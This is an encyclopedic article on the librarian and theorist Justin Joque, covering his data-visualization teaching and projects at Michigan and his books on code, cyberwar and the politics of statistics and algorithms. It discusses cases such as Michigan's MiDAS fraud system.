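# Justin Joque: University of Michigan librarian and critical theorist of computation

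## Education and work at the University of Michigan Library

Justin Joque is the visualization librarian at the University of Michigan Library. He helps students and researchers find, prepare and analyse data and show it in charts, maps and other graphics. He has also written two books of critical theory about computing: *Deconstruction Machines: Writing in the Age of Cyberwar* (2018) and *Revolutionary Mathematics: Artificial Intelligence, Statistics, and the Logic of Capitalism* (2022). Critical theory is a tradition of social philosophy that examines how ideas and institutions sustain power and aims to change them. The Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers, gave it its name in the 1930s. Its writers often ask how something that seems neutral came about and whom it serves.

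Joque studied history as an undergraduate at the University of Michigan. He earned a Master of Science in Information from the university's School of Information, concentrating in information analysis and retrieval, and then a PhD in communications from the European Graduate School, a private institution in Switzerland and Malta. His Michigan staff profile does not list dates for these degrees, but he had the doctorate by 2018, when he applied for a federal grant.

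Joque came to the library through geographic information systems (GIS), the software for storing, analysing and mapping data tied to places. He had taken a couple of GIS courses as a student, and he called them a launching point in September 2020, in Visualizing the Future's *Recording and Notes from our September Live Update*, an online question session for a library project that he directed. He started at Michigan "in 2011, maybe", as a GIS librarian. A couple of years later he was getting more and more questions about data visualization in general. Duke University had just created a post for the subject and given it to Angela Zoss, who began there in 2012. Joque was able to change the focus of his own post from GIS to visualization, and he then immediately travelled to North Carolina to see how Zoss and others there worked. He had made the change by April 2014, when his present title appeared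 in a university article.

His university profile lists him as visualization librarian in the library's social sciences group and in its Clark Library, which holds maps, government information and data. He is also an adjunct lecturer in curriculum support in the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts. The profile is undated and the only book it lists is the one from 2018, so parts of it may be some years old.

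### What the job involves

Joque explained how the service worked in a 2014 blog post for data librarians, signed jointly with Amber Leahey of the University of Toronto. Visualization draws on statistics, computer science and design, and people in most fields have some use for it. A library can share this knowledge across the campus, whereas it stays within each department if departments build their own support.

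At Michigan most of the work took the form of consultations, in which a librarian taught the visitor a technique and a suitable program, and the visitor made the graphic. The choice of program was a compromise between what the visitor already knew and what would do the job best. Joque acknowledged that helping someone with a graph for an article fits easily into a consultation, but that an interactive website or a picture of terabytes of data usually takes more hours than a librarian can give to one project. In such cases the library can still help the researcher understand what resources the project will need. The mix of services has changed little since. The library's current guide, *Data Visualization*, lists open workshops, teaching inside courses, individual consultations and help with finding data sets.

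In the winter of 2014, Joque taught a one-credit course on Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* with Patrick Tonks of the university's Institute for the Humanities. Tonks had the idea and recruited Joque for the technical side, according to the University of Michigan's *Mapping Moby Dick* (2014). The twelve students read a few chapters before each class and discussed them, and each had to make a map explaining some aspect of the novel by the end of term. They used ArcGIS for maps, R for charts, Cytoscape for network diagrams, and Adobe Illustrator for drawing and cleanup.

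The class used "map" to mean much more than a geographic map. Joque told students that the dots in a network diagram stand for things such as people, books or places, and the lines for relationships between them; the distance between dots has no meaning. Unlike a plot summary, which runs in a single line, a network can show how much in a novel is connected at once. One philosophy student planned a subway map of a voyage by two characters from another whaling ship, the Town-Ho. Stations would represent events, hubs would represent meetings between two ships, and bus routes from the hubs would show where a piece of information travelled next, skipping the physical journey in between. Another student gathered Melville's passages about the harpooner Queequeg and his fictional home island, and used the customs they describe to work out what the island must contain. Joque's reason for teaching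 such a course was that students and professionals in every field increasingly have to deal with the world as images and data, which in his view takes "an entirely different set of literacies" from those of the essay.

He also trained students on the job. Before the pandemic interrupted the internships, he usually had five or six interns at a time, about half from library science and half from data science. Clark Labs, a University of Michigan Library blog that Joque edited and whose team he coordinated, lists eighteen interns between 2015 and 2019. Most came from the School of Information, but others studied art history, physics, anthropology and natural resources. They tried out software on existing data sets and wrote tutorials for other researchers on what had worked and what had gone wrong. When a prospective student asked in 2020 whether to skip library school for a data science degree,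 Joque advised against abandoning the library degree and recommended adding data and design courses to it. He said the people he had seen move into the field had mostly done so through hands-on work with others already in it.

### Teaching beyond the tool

Joque and Zoss call their approach to teaching "teaching beyond the tool". Joque thinks Zoss coined the phrase, and Zoss credits him with the approach. They objected that librarians taught visualization through separate sessions on particular programs, such as R, Tableau and Excel. Such lessons date quickly. Andy Rutkowski, their colleague at the University of Southern California, pointed out that several programs they taught with had gone behind paywalls or subscriptions during a single grant. Joque argued that a student who has learned a principle of design can work out how to apply it in R and later in Stata, another statistics package.

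His second reason was that when the technology drives the work, "it sort of makes choices for you." A charting program comes with default colours, scales and chart types, and anyone who accepts them decides what readers will notice without realising it. Joque wants students to be able to explain why they made something green, or why they used size instead of colour to show a quantity. Zoss argued more broadly that teachers should ask what assumptions and values come with a tool, and show students how to work with or around it to get the graphic they want. Neither of them proposed dropping software from the classroom, but Zoss advised including some teaching that needs no tool in every session about one.

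Joque likes to use *Semiology of Graphics* for this, a 1960s book by the French cartographer Jacques Bertin. He called it "amazingly weird" because Bertin tries to break down almost everything that a graphic can show. Bertin lists position on the page, size, lightness, texture, colour, orientation and shape, and asks what kind of information a reader can get from each. For example, a student mapping the populations of towns could use circles of different sizes, which let a reader see which town is larger and roughly by how much. Different hues would only tell the towns apart, since green is not more than red. A student who has read Bertin will almost certainly consider this choice instead of letting the program make it.

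Joque gave this account when asked about the theories behind his research. He also named the design writers Edward Tufte and Stephanie Evergreen, and said he takes from such writers whatever is easy to explain to students. He remarked that what he had described was perhaps more teaching than research. He did not mention the philosophers his books draw on.

It is hard to say how well the method works. The claim that principles carry over from one program to the next is plausible, but it rests on the experience of people who teach this way. When someone in the 2020 audience asked whether the presenters had compared students' actual skills with the students' own estimates, the presenters said they were interested and wanted to build assessment into each of their teaching modules.

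### Visualizing the Future

Joque, Zoss and Rutkowski set up Visualizing the Future, a national project on data visualization in libraries, to spread this way of teaching. They had met through an association of social science data librarians and felt that their specialty had no conference of its own. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the US federal agency that supports libraries, funded the project as a partnership of their three universities, with Joque as director. Its stated aim was to move library teaching beyond hands-on software tutorials to a "nuanced, critical understanding of visualization".

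They made their case to the agency in the University of Michigan's grant proposal, *Visualizing the Future Symposia*. Few library schools taught the subject, so librarians had to learn it in mid-career, and the training they could get was mostly about particular tools. The work was also new. About half of the 36 people Zoss had surveyed, at 30 institutions, had officially taken it up within the previous two years. Meanwhile, the excitement and funding went to giant screens and high-performance computing. The three organisers accepted that such equipment had its place, but they worried that it would draw attention from support that a wide range of libraries could offer. They also wanted ethics to be part of the ordinary teaching of charts and maps. As a model for this, they named CritLib, a movement of librarians who bring questions of social justice into their work, and they cited Safiya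 Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a study of racism in search engines.

The plan was to recruit twelve librarians as fellows, have each spend four months on a problem from their own workplace, and then build teaching materials together. Thirteen took part, from large universities, small colleges and the Seattle Public Library. One was a former Clark Labs intern who had since become a data librarian at Cornell University. *Report on August 2019 Meeting*, by Joque, Rutkowski and Zoss, describes a three-day meeting in Ann Arbor where the group settled on six products: instructional materials, a repository of examples, a guide for new librarians, a website, publications and a white paper.

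In September 2020, Joque, Zoss and Rutkowski reported in *Visualizing the Future Update* that the pandemic had led the organisers to cancel that summer's public symposium, scale back the travel and project work they expected of the fellows, and seek an extension of the grant. At one point 135 people were watching the update. Only 22 per cent of those who answered a poll had visualization as their main role, which suggests that the demand came largely from librarians who had to fit the subject in beside other duties. In *Register for our Public Symposium*, Joque, Rutkowski and Zoss (2021) announced that the closing symposium would be held online in November 2021, free of charge.

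Several of the promised materials are public. The ethics module, which the team released with Visualizing the Future's *Announcing our Ethics in Data Visualization Instruction Module* (2021), consists of slides with instructor notes and two activities, and teachers may swap in examples that suit their students. A second set, Visualizing the Future's Data Visualization 101, also includes recordings of each lesson, so a library without a specialist can show them. There is also a handbook for people new to the job, with reading lists and training materials. The organisers had proposed to judge their success by feedback from participants and reviewers and by how many people used the materials. Those measures can show that librarians found the project useful, but not whether their students got better at reading or making charts.

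Joque's main piece of writing from the project is an article with Negeen Aghassibake and Matthew Sisk, both project fellows, in the *Journal of Interactive Technology and Pedagogy*. *Supporting Data Visualization Services in Academic Libraries* (Aghassibake, Joque and Sisk, 2020) advises libraries on how to set up a service like Michigan's. It reviews three earlier surveys of the field, which together covered about 35 institutions, most of them university libraries in the United States. In one of these, Zoss's survey, the two most common activities were consultations and short workshops or lectures, and only about a third of respondents had the word "visualization" in their job title.

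Their main recommendation is to start with staff. A library should decide which skills and services it wants to offer before it decides what equipment to build, because display walls and software projects decay when nobody has time to maintain them. It should also check first that people on campus want the service, that staff have hours set aside for it, and that there is money for the programs they plan to teach and a room to use. An ordinary room with a projector is enough. The surveys support the premise that libraries help mostly through consultations and workshops, which depend on staff time. They do not compare libraries that started with staff to libraries that started with equipment, so the advice itself comes from what the authors and their colleagues had seen go wrong.

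The same holds for the list of competencies at the end of the article, which the authors present as their collective experience. Someone who offers these services should have a sense of design, a working knowledge of many kinds of graphic and many programs, and some familiarity with a coding language, most likely R or Python, though the authors do not expect anyone to master all the tools. On ethics, they say a librarian should be able to tell when a graphic misleads and be in a position to refuse to make a biased one.

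## Programming languages, cyberwar and Deconstruction Machines

At the library, Joque taught students to notice the choices they were leaving to a charting program. His philosophical writing examines the languages used to write such programs. His 2016 essay "The Invention of the Object", published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, is about object-oriented programming, a very common way of organising large programs.

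### What counts as an object

An object in this sense bundles data with the operations that work on it. In *Applied Metaphysics* (2018), Gabriel Yoran explains the idea with a simulation of the solar system. The programmer first writes a class, a general description of the data that every planet has, such as its diameter and surface temperature. Earth and Jupiter are separate objects of that class. The rest of the program can change Earth's temperature only through an operation that the class provides, and that operation can reject an impossible value, such as one below absolute zero. Programmers call this restriction encapsulation.

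Joque traces object-oriented programming through three systems. Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard designed the Simula language in Norway in the 1960s to describe and simulate complex systems. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad was an early program for drawing on a computer. Smalltalk, which Alan Kay and his collaborators developed later, interests Joque most because they wanted the language to reflect a complete and consistent theory of computing. Many later languages gave up that rigour and mixed objects with older styles of programming.

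The history includes a move away from mathematics. The designers of Algol, an earlier language, had tried to give programming a single logical and mathematical structure. In Smalltalk, objects work by sending each other messages, and what a message means depends on the object that receives it. For example, "+" means addition when a number receives it, so 1 + 2 gives 3, and joining when a piece of text receives it, so "a" + "b" gives "ab".

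Joque concludes that objects in a program depend on the physical machine but need language to separate them from one another. A computer's memory is a long row of numbers, and the programmer's description determines which belong to Earth and which to Jupiter. This conflicts with object-oriented ontology, a school of philosophy associated with Graham Harman, which holds that things exist independently of human perception and that none of their relations, with people or with other things, exhausts what they are. Joque thinks object-oriented programming is closer to the view of philosophers who hold that language mediates what exists.

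Yoran, who studied under Harman, sees "astonishing parallels" between object-oriented programming and object-oriented ontology. In both, objects have an inside that outsiders cannot fully reach, and they deal with other objects indirectly. Inheritance complicates the comparison because it lets a programmer define one class as a special case of another. In Yoran's simulation, planets and stars both inherit features from a class for celestial bodies, so editing that class may change how every planet works inside. For Joque, this means that an object is never fully independent, because a classification written elsewhere affects how it works inside. Yoran acknowledges that object-oriented ontology has no place for such hierarchies, but gives more weight to the similarities.

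Joque has the better case about programming, where people do draw the boundaries of objects. It is less clear that this counts against Harman, since stones and trees may have boundaries that nobody drew, and Yoran himself says that the philosophy only borrowed its name from programmers. Joque also remarks that the variety of object-oriented languages suggests that the concept of an object is not fixed and has to be worked out in language. Programmers' own debates support him on this. In *Object Disorientation* (2025), Wyrich, Hofmeister and colleagues were still reviewing academic papers and practitioners' blogs to identify the essence of object-oriented programming.

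### Code as a text that reads

*Deconstruction Machines* came out two years after the essay, with a foreword by the French philosopher Catherine Malabou. Joque again treats code as language, but here he writes about cyberwar, roughly the attacks that states and other groups carry out on and through computer networks.

The title *Deconstruction Machines* refers to deconstruction, Jacques Derrida's way of reading, which shows how a text undermines the distinctions and meanings it relies on. Derrida developed it in the mid-1960s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Derrida* lists the opposition between speech and writing as one target of deconstruction. Philosophers had often ranked speech above writing because a speaker is there to explain what he means, while a text can reach anyone without its writer there to explain it. Derrida answered that this is true of all language,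 because words only work if other people can repeat them in the speaker's absence.

Joque begins his argument by claiming that a program is a text that reads other texts. According to van Niekerk's summary in *Justin Joque, Deconstruction Machines* (2019), code takes in text, interprets its "meaning" and puts out more text. For instance, a login page takes a name and a password, checks whether they match and returns a message.

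Programmers cannot determine in advance every way their program will interpret its input. Many programmers, most of whom never meet, build a large system piece by piece over decades, and nobody understands all of it. Some of the code is also out of sight, such as the low-level firmware that controls a hard drive. Joque's last chapter discusses the Equation Group, a team of hackers who attacked this firmware. Follis (2019), in *Justin Joque, Deconstruction Machines*, stresses Joque's further claim that code, like any other writing, always carries an "autodeconstruction immanent to the logic of the program". On this view, a program can be turned against itself from the start, however well it was written.

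An attacker exploits this by giving the program input that its programmers did not expect. The program still follows its own rules, but in doing so it does what the programmers wanted to prevent. It is like a clerk who has orders to carry out whatever is written on the papers in a certain tray. A visitor who slips a sheet into the tray can command the clerk without breaking a lock or changing the orders.

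This is why Joque, in *Deconstruction Machines*, describes cyberattacks as "a militarized form of deconstruction". An army attacking a power station looks for the point where its software works against itself, much as a critic does with a philosopher's text, but in order to break it rather than understand it. The army's own systems also consist of code, and once one side has found and used a flaw, somebody else will probably use it again, perhaps against the side that found it. Joque calls the result "mutually assured deconstruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Van Niekerk thinks this gives a fresh look at the old comparison between nuclear war and cyberwar. He also finds an implication throughout the book that cyberwar will end up preventing itself.

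Engineers would readily accept, without Derrida, that big, old systems contain flaws that nobody intended. The claim that every program must contain the means of its own undoing is much stronger, and a history of successful attacks cannot establish it, because such a history leaves out the programs that withstood attack. The comparison with literature also has a weak point. Programmers can often write down exactly what a program is supposed to do, which nobody can do for a novel, and they can then test the program and repair it when it fails. A defender of Joque could reply that this description is also a text, and that its writers can leave things out. That seems right, but it shows only that perfect security is hard to be sure of, not that it is impossible.

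### Stuxnet and the word "cyberwar"

The first chapter is about space and time. Joque contrasts the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which cut the country off from global networks, with Moonlight Maze, a Russian intrusion into American networks in the late 1990s. The Moonlight Maze intruders wanted data to flow freely so they could copy it. Attackers can therefore gain either by blocking a network or by keeping it open.

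Joque writes of the "strategic value of slowness" in cyberattacks, which people usually think of as instant. His example is Stuxnet, a virus that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It spread very slowly, which, according to Follis, helped it, with partial success, to escape detection and stay within Iran. In *Fog Machines*, a later essay for the online magazine Real Life, Joque adds that the virus was probably the work of the United States and Israel, and that it played false data to make everything look normal while the centrifuges spun out of control.

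The false data fit Joque's theory well, because the operators were reading a text that no longer described their machines. The slow spread fits it less well. Joque emphasises how little control authors have over what they write, but the slow spread looks like a deliberate choice by people who got much of what they wanted. Still, their control had limits, since the virus did not stay hidden or entirely inside Iran.

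Van Niekerk mainly objects to Joque's use of the word "cyberwar". Joque counts the attacks on Estonia among the early outbreaks of cyberwar and says Russia increasingly appeared to have waged a cyberwar on the 2016 American election. Van Niekerk replies that both descriptions are strongly disputed and that neither case seems likely to meet the legal definition of an act of war. He grants that Joque elsewhere places cyberwar "between war and nonwar".

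Joque returned to the question in *Fog Machines*, where he considered the political scientist Thomas Rid's view that so-called cyberwar is only a continuation of sabotage, propaganda and older kinds of military action. Joque admitted that the term may sound dated, but he kept it because people need a name for what is new about connected, targeted attacks through digital networks, and because armed forces use it and spend money on it. He also thought the 2016 election had changed what the word covers. Earlier discussion had mostly been about physical damage, such as damage to a power grid, but attackers were now using information systems against other information systems, such as elections and the media.

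This is a fair reason for having a word, but it does not answer the legal point, because an army can call something cyberwar even if it is not an act of war. The word may also do harm. *Bridging the gap between cyberwar and cyberpeace* (2021) argues that the preoccupation with cyberwar has militarised the debate about computer security. Joque is open to this objection because he stretches the term to cover conflicts between states and their own citizens.

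Van Niekerk also objects that Joque leaves out the military side of the subject, including the strategists who advocated cyberwarfare, the doctrine documents, and related ideas such as electronic warfare. Van Niekerk suggests Russia's annexation of Crimea as a case in which cyber operations formed part of a larger campaign. These omissions barely affect Joque's claims about code. They matter more for the word "militarized", because a reader would want to know whether armies plan their attacks in anything like the way Joque describes.

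### Cryptography and the state

Joque's third chapter turns to the conflict between states and their own populations, and his main example is cryptography. From the Second World War until the 1970s, the US government, through its National Security Agency (NSA), tightly controlled knowledge of advanced ciphers. Then universities and the public gained access to computers, and the computer industry began to build encryption into its products. Over about thirty years, cryptography went from a secret government craft to an open branch of mathematics. The NSA tried to keep its technology secret, and later to build backdoors into public standards, but too many companies and researchers had a stake in cryptography for the agency to keep control.

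The state cannot simply ban encryption, because society, including the state, needs it to function and to keep the digital economy secure. But encryption also lets citizens hide from the state, so, as Joque puts it, "the individual's access to cryptography threatens the whole". Like encryption, The Onion Router, a network for anonymous communication, came out of the state, and people now use it to resist the state.

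To explain this, Joque places cryptography between the state and the "war machine", French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term for forces that arise outside the state and that the state tries to capture. He also draws on Michel Foucault, Jacques Lacan and Malabou. Follis finds the book demanding and at times long-winded. The history of cryptography, at least, is clear without the theoretical vocabulary. It is good evidence that a government can depend on a tool that weakens its control, but weaker evidence for deconstruction in particular, because the contradiction lies in what the government wants and would exist even if the encryption software had no flaws.

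### Sabu and the problem of resistance

In the fourth chapter, Joque asks whether people can use networks to resist the state. He discusses the hacker collective Anonymous and then Hector Xavier Monsegur, known as Sabu, who belonged to its circle and to a related group, LulzSec. After his arrest, Sabu became an FBI informant.

Follis does not find it surprising that Sabu informed, since many people do after an arrest. He is struck by what happened next in Joque's account. Under the FBI's direction, Sabu and his collaborators broke into scores of foreign government websites, in countries including Turkey, Brazil and Syria. They also broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, where they took subscribers' credit card details, copied emails that later went to WikiLeaks, and wiped the servers. Throughout, Sabu publicly celebrated his defiance of the state.

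The hackers thought they were attacking governments and corporations, but a government agency was directing one of their leaders. The Stratfor emails still reached WikiLeaks, as an activist might have wanted, so it is hard to say who was using whom. Joque concludes that when a state takes over political resistance for unclear purposes, it becomes difficult to resist the state and even to judge whether any resistance has worked.

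Follis calls this perhaps the most engaging part of the book and thinks it brings the earlier theory together convincingly. The case does suit the theory, since Sabu's followers read his messages as a rebel's and could not see the purposes they served. But the case involves one informant in a loose network where members often did not know each other's names, and it may apply less well to groups whose members meet in person. In *Fog Machines*, Joque argued that the left should study local conditions each time and not assume that a tactic that worked once will work again. This practical lesson does not depend on how typical Sabu was.

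### Deconstruction at a security workshop

Joque later brought these ideas to people who design secure systems. He wrote *Deconstructing Cybersecurity* (2020) with S. M. Taiabul Haque, a computer scientist who studies how people use security and privacy tools, for the New Security Paradigms Workshop, held online that October. They argue that actual systems are necessarily insecure and that the concepts people use to understand security are insecure too. They propose deconstruction as a way to question a system's assumptions, and apply it to user authentication, digital rights management, software vulnerabilities and cyberwar.

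User authentication is how a system checks that people are who they claim to be. It assumes a firm distinction between the real user and an impostor. But the system only receives a sign of the user, such as a password or a fingerprint scan, and because the user has to be able to present that sign repeatedly, somebody else may be able to present it too. This is close to Derrida's point that writing has to work when its author is absent.

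Digital rights management is software that limits what buyers can do with a film, song or book, usually to stop them from copying it. It relies on distinguishing use from copying, and customers from pirates. But the seller has to give customers a film their devices can play while trying to stop those same customers from copying it. Because the trusted user is also the suspected attacker, stronger protection alone will not solve this problem.

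Joque and Haque also limit the method, using ontological security, a person's sense that the self and the world are stable and continuous, to separate helpful uses of deconstruction from harmful ones. The limit makes sense, because designers can benefit from doubting their assumptions, but users would be worse off if they could trust nothing on a screen. The four examples show that deconstruction can describe problems in computer security. Testing whether it helps designers spot those problems sooner would require comparing teams that use it with teams that do not.

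## How Revolutionary Mathematics came about and what it says of algorithms

Joque's second book, *Revolutionary Mathematics*, like his first, started from systems that fail. He told Lydia Nobbs, a doctoral student in politics who interviewed him about the book, that he had been reading media scholars on algorithms and was struck by how often the algorithms did not work. He admired the growing literature on algorithmic bias, including the work of Safiya Noble and Virginia Eubanks. But he told Talia Baroncelli, in a video interview also titled *Revolutionary Mathematics*, that this literature lacked an account of how algorithms get their power. He thought fixing a biased algorithm would not be enough, because the problem also lay in the institutions that enforce its results and in the economy around them.

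### The Michigan unemployment system

His main example came from his own state, Michigan, which in 2013 began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the project to the state's money troubles after the 2008 crisis. The unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

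Joque told Nobbs that MiDAS falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud and cut off their benefits, and that they had no way to appeal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the state's own audit, which covers October 2013 to August 2015. A computer program alone had decided 40,195 of the cases under review, and the reviewers reversed 85 per cent of those fraud findings, or about 34,000. That figure counts cases, and one person could have several. In another 22,589 cases, the program had flagged possible fraud and passed the case to an investigator. The reviewers reversed 44 per cent of these, or about 9,900.

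Joque's figure is therefore about right for the findings that no human had checked, but too low for all the false findings. Michigan Public (2023) gives the agency's later estimate of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. Some of his other details are off. Claimants could appeal, and appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. He told Baroncelli that the system cost a couple of million dollars, but Bridge Michigan puts the cost at $52 million. He also called the system "just flat out wrong". According to the state, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them during the weeks of the claim.

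Carr describes claimants who lost wages, tax refunds, cars and homes because of the accusations, and some who went bankrupt. When they challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants argued that the state had denied them due process, the right to a fair procedure before it takes something from them. The court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages over such a violation if the law gives them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud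 Findings* (2022). The two sides then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only about 3,000 people qualified, because the settlement covered those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard.

Joque argued that someone who cannot buy food is no better off for the algorithm having been wrong. MiDAS supports this, since the state acted on the system's findings long before anyone had shown them to be true. It is a weaker example for the part of the book about statistics, because the errors the state described came from treating overpayments as fraud and matching wages to the wrong weeks, which a clerk following badly written rules could also have done.

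### From "Infidel Mathematics" to the finished book

In 2018 Joque was planning the book with John Cheney-Lippold, a University of Michigan scholar of digital culture. The title of their draft overview, *Infidel Mathematics*, alludes to the philosopher George Berkeley, who addressed an attack on the calculus to "an infidel mathematician" in 1734. Berkeley complained that mathematicians who scoffed at religious mysteries relied on mysteries of their own, quantities they treated as nonzero in one step and as zero in the next. The calculus worked anyway, and Joque writes of "mysteries" in the finished book because people can build a great deal on an idea that nobody has fully justified.

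In *Infidel Mathematics*, Joque and Cheney-Lippold compared the rise of new statistical methods to Taylorism, the minute management of factory work that transformed industry. They thought that common forms of resistance, such as calls for individual autonomy or for encryption, end up repeating the structures they oppose. Their clearest example of a system out of human control was austerity. They wrote that algorithms trading stocks with one another had forced governments to cut spending. Michigan did cut its budget before it built MiDAS, but Carr attributes the cuts to a recession and falling revenue, not to trading algorithms.

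Much of the overview survived in the finished book. The publisher, Verso Books, opens its description with a sentence nearly identical to one in the overview, about how algorithms and statistics mediate finance, politics, shopping and knowledge. Joque also kept the shift from frequentist to Bayesian statistics, the comparison between statistics and Marx's commodity, and the claim that seizing the means of production is partly a metaphysical task. But he published the book alone, and without the "road map for resistance" that the overview had offered.

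### Objectification

The book's central idea is objectification, which Joque takes from the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. He is more interested in things that take over people's work, including making decisions, than in the usual sense of objectification, which is treating a person as a thing.

Joque explained the idea to Baroncelli using the example of a cup of coffee. Suppose a café charges three dollars. The price reflects relations between the people who grow the beans, ship them, own the building, serve the coffee and buy it, but the customer sees only a number on a sign. Even if she finds the price absurd and thinks the coffee is worth $1.50, she must pay three dollars or go without. Joque calls things like the price metaphysical, meaning that they are real without being physical, since the price is not a physical property of the coffee but still determines whether she gets any.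 He also calls capitalism "the original machine learning", because markets keep track of labour and goods and give people back a price.

A credit score works in a similar way. A scoring company turns a person's past dealings into a number, and lenders consult that number instead of judging for themselves whom to trust with money. Somebody with a low score may pay more for a loan or get none, and people start arranging their finances to raise their scores. Someone who thinks the system is ridiculous and refuses to take part will probably still need a score to get a mortgage. In the book, Joque writes that what matters most about credit reports is whether they "produce a world that corresponds to their priorities", not whether they are accurate.

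Taylor Hines quotes this passage in *Meet the New Math, Same as the Old Math*, a review in the magazine Damage, along with Joque's example of an airline worker who looks at a screen after a cancelled flight and says that the computer won't let her change anything. The passenger can't get another flight by arguing, however good the argument. Joque does not think objectification is always harmful, since it can spare people the tedious work of remembering or negotiating everything themselves.

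The explanation is convincing for one person facing a shop or a bank. Joque goes further when he says that "no amount of belief or critique" can unsettle these systems. A bank can fail when enough depositors stop trusting it, so disbelief does matter when many people act on it. His two examples also differ politically. Nobody sets the general level of prices, but a company writes the formula for a credit score, and a legislature can order the company to change it. MiDAS was more like the score, because an agency had commissioned it and could stop using it to decide cases.

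### Why exposing the process is not enough

Many Marxists have hoped to undo such effects through dereification, the attempt to show that what looks like a natural fact is a product of social relations. Joque associates the emphasis on dereification with the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who described how a relation between people takes on the character of a thing. In this approach, the critic shows workers what is really going on so that they can change it.

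Joque rejects this as a final aim for two reasons. Understanding a credit score does not get anyone a loan, and there is no world without abstractions to return to, because people need ideas such as price, value and probability to organise work and move goods. He told Nobbs that dereification is "only an aid" to making different and fairer abstractions.

Hines agrees with the warning but thinks Joque forgets it. After saying that exposing algorithms will not disarm them, Joque spends much of the book exposing the mathematics behind them, and then calls for new mathematical "mysteries". Hines replies that new mysteries will not help unless the material conditions of people's lives change. Hines compares this to waking up, which people hate because they have to go to work, not because of anything mysterious about sleep. Joque can accept most of this. He told Nobbs that the political economy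 in which statistics operates needs to change, and studying a system is a sensible step even if it is not the last one. But Hines is right that the phrase "revolutionary mathematics" invites readers to expect more from mathematics than Joque does.

Joque also differs from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who treated things as participants in social life alongside people. He agrees that objects maintain social relations, but thinks they do so only because people have already encoded those relations in them. He criticises Latour, as he did the object-oriented philosophers in his 2016 essay, for starting with solid objects and moving from there to relations. Joque prefers to start with relations and ask how they produced the object.

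This is a little unfair to Latour, who liked the example of the speed bump, to which planners have delegated the work of a traffic policeman. That is very close to encoding a social relation. Joque still differs in asking which relations of domination went into the object and who profits from it.

### YouTube and the reproduction of the past

Joque draws on Moishe Postone, a historian and interpreter of Marx, to explain how domination gets into an algorithm without anyone intending it. Postone distinguished concrete domination, such as a violent act against a particular person, from abstract domination, the pressure of a system in which everyone has to work and compete to live. Joque thinks the two reinforce each other, because capitalism takes up old forms of racial and sexual domination and profits from them in new ways.

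Joque's example is YouTube's recommendations. A viewer clicks on a video, and the site begins to suggest white supremacist or anti-trans material. The engineers built the program to increase profit, not to promote this material, but it came to recommend more extreme videos because they keep people watching. The company then earns money from reactionary videos while its recommendations bring them more viewers.

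Joque gave no figures on how many viewers follow this path, so his example shows how radicalisation could happen rather than how common it is. The mechanism also does not strictly need capitalism, since a public broadcaster that rewarded its staff only for viewing time could end up with the same recommendations. Profit explains why a company would choose such a target and keep it.

In *Technology has been turned against humanity's very survival* (2022), an excerpt from the book, Joque disputes Chris Anderson's claim in Wired that companies with enough data no longer need models of the world. He argues that people still decide how to build a machine learning model, how to stop it from fitting the quirks of old data, and how to interpret its results. The data also come from a society with a history. He cites the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who found that networks push people towards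 others like themselves. If a town's schools and neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a program that predicts friendships from existing ones will suggest segregated friendships. Joque says such systems reproduce the past because they are built only to predict.

Joque agrees with the informatics scholar Geoffrey Bowker that categories such as race have real consequences even when they rest on bad premises, and that nobody could identify those consequences without the categories. This gives programmers a reason not to simply delete them.

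### "Another objectification is possible"

Joque sums up his alternative in the slogan "another objectification is possible". Even if people cannot live without abstractions, they can try to change which relations they build into them. He thinks existing tools can serve emancipatory projects, and mentions climate models. He does not regard Bayesian statistics as a bourgeois method that socialists should replace. But he warns that existing tools carry assumptions from the market, and that capitalism tends to absorb projects that oppose it.

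In *On Revolutionary Mathematics*, the sociologist David Beer praises Joque's explanations of particular statistical methods but says that the connections between the mathematics and capitalism are very thin, sometimes almost invisible. He finds Joque's repeated calls for new mysteries and new objectifications too vague to be a proposal. He suspects that computing and capitalism are now too entangled to separate, and that life under a different automated system might feel much the same.

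Beer is largely right about the links. Joque told Baroncelli about Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran differently during them, and about Greyball, a program Uber used to hide rides from government regulators. In both cases, companies used data to deceive because it was profitable, but neither deception depended on a particular kind of mathematics. Felix Stalder (2023) writes in *Truth according to informational capital* that states were turning their subjects' lives into data in the eighteenth century, and that large corporations took up the practice at the end of the nineteenth. Governing people through numbers is therefore older than the statistics Joque writes about, and it has served political purposes as well as profit. Joque's case for a closer link rests on the rise of Bayesian statistics.

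Joque gave Nobbs, not Beer, an answer to the complaint about content. When Nobbs asked what would make another objectification possible, he said "that's a whole other book" and that the question cannot be "rationally approached". He thought people have to work it out in particular struggles. He compared it to Derrida's idea of a democracy "to come", which nobody can know beforehand and which may never arrive. He told Baroncelli that he would have been more concrete about the path forward if he had known what it was.

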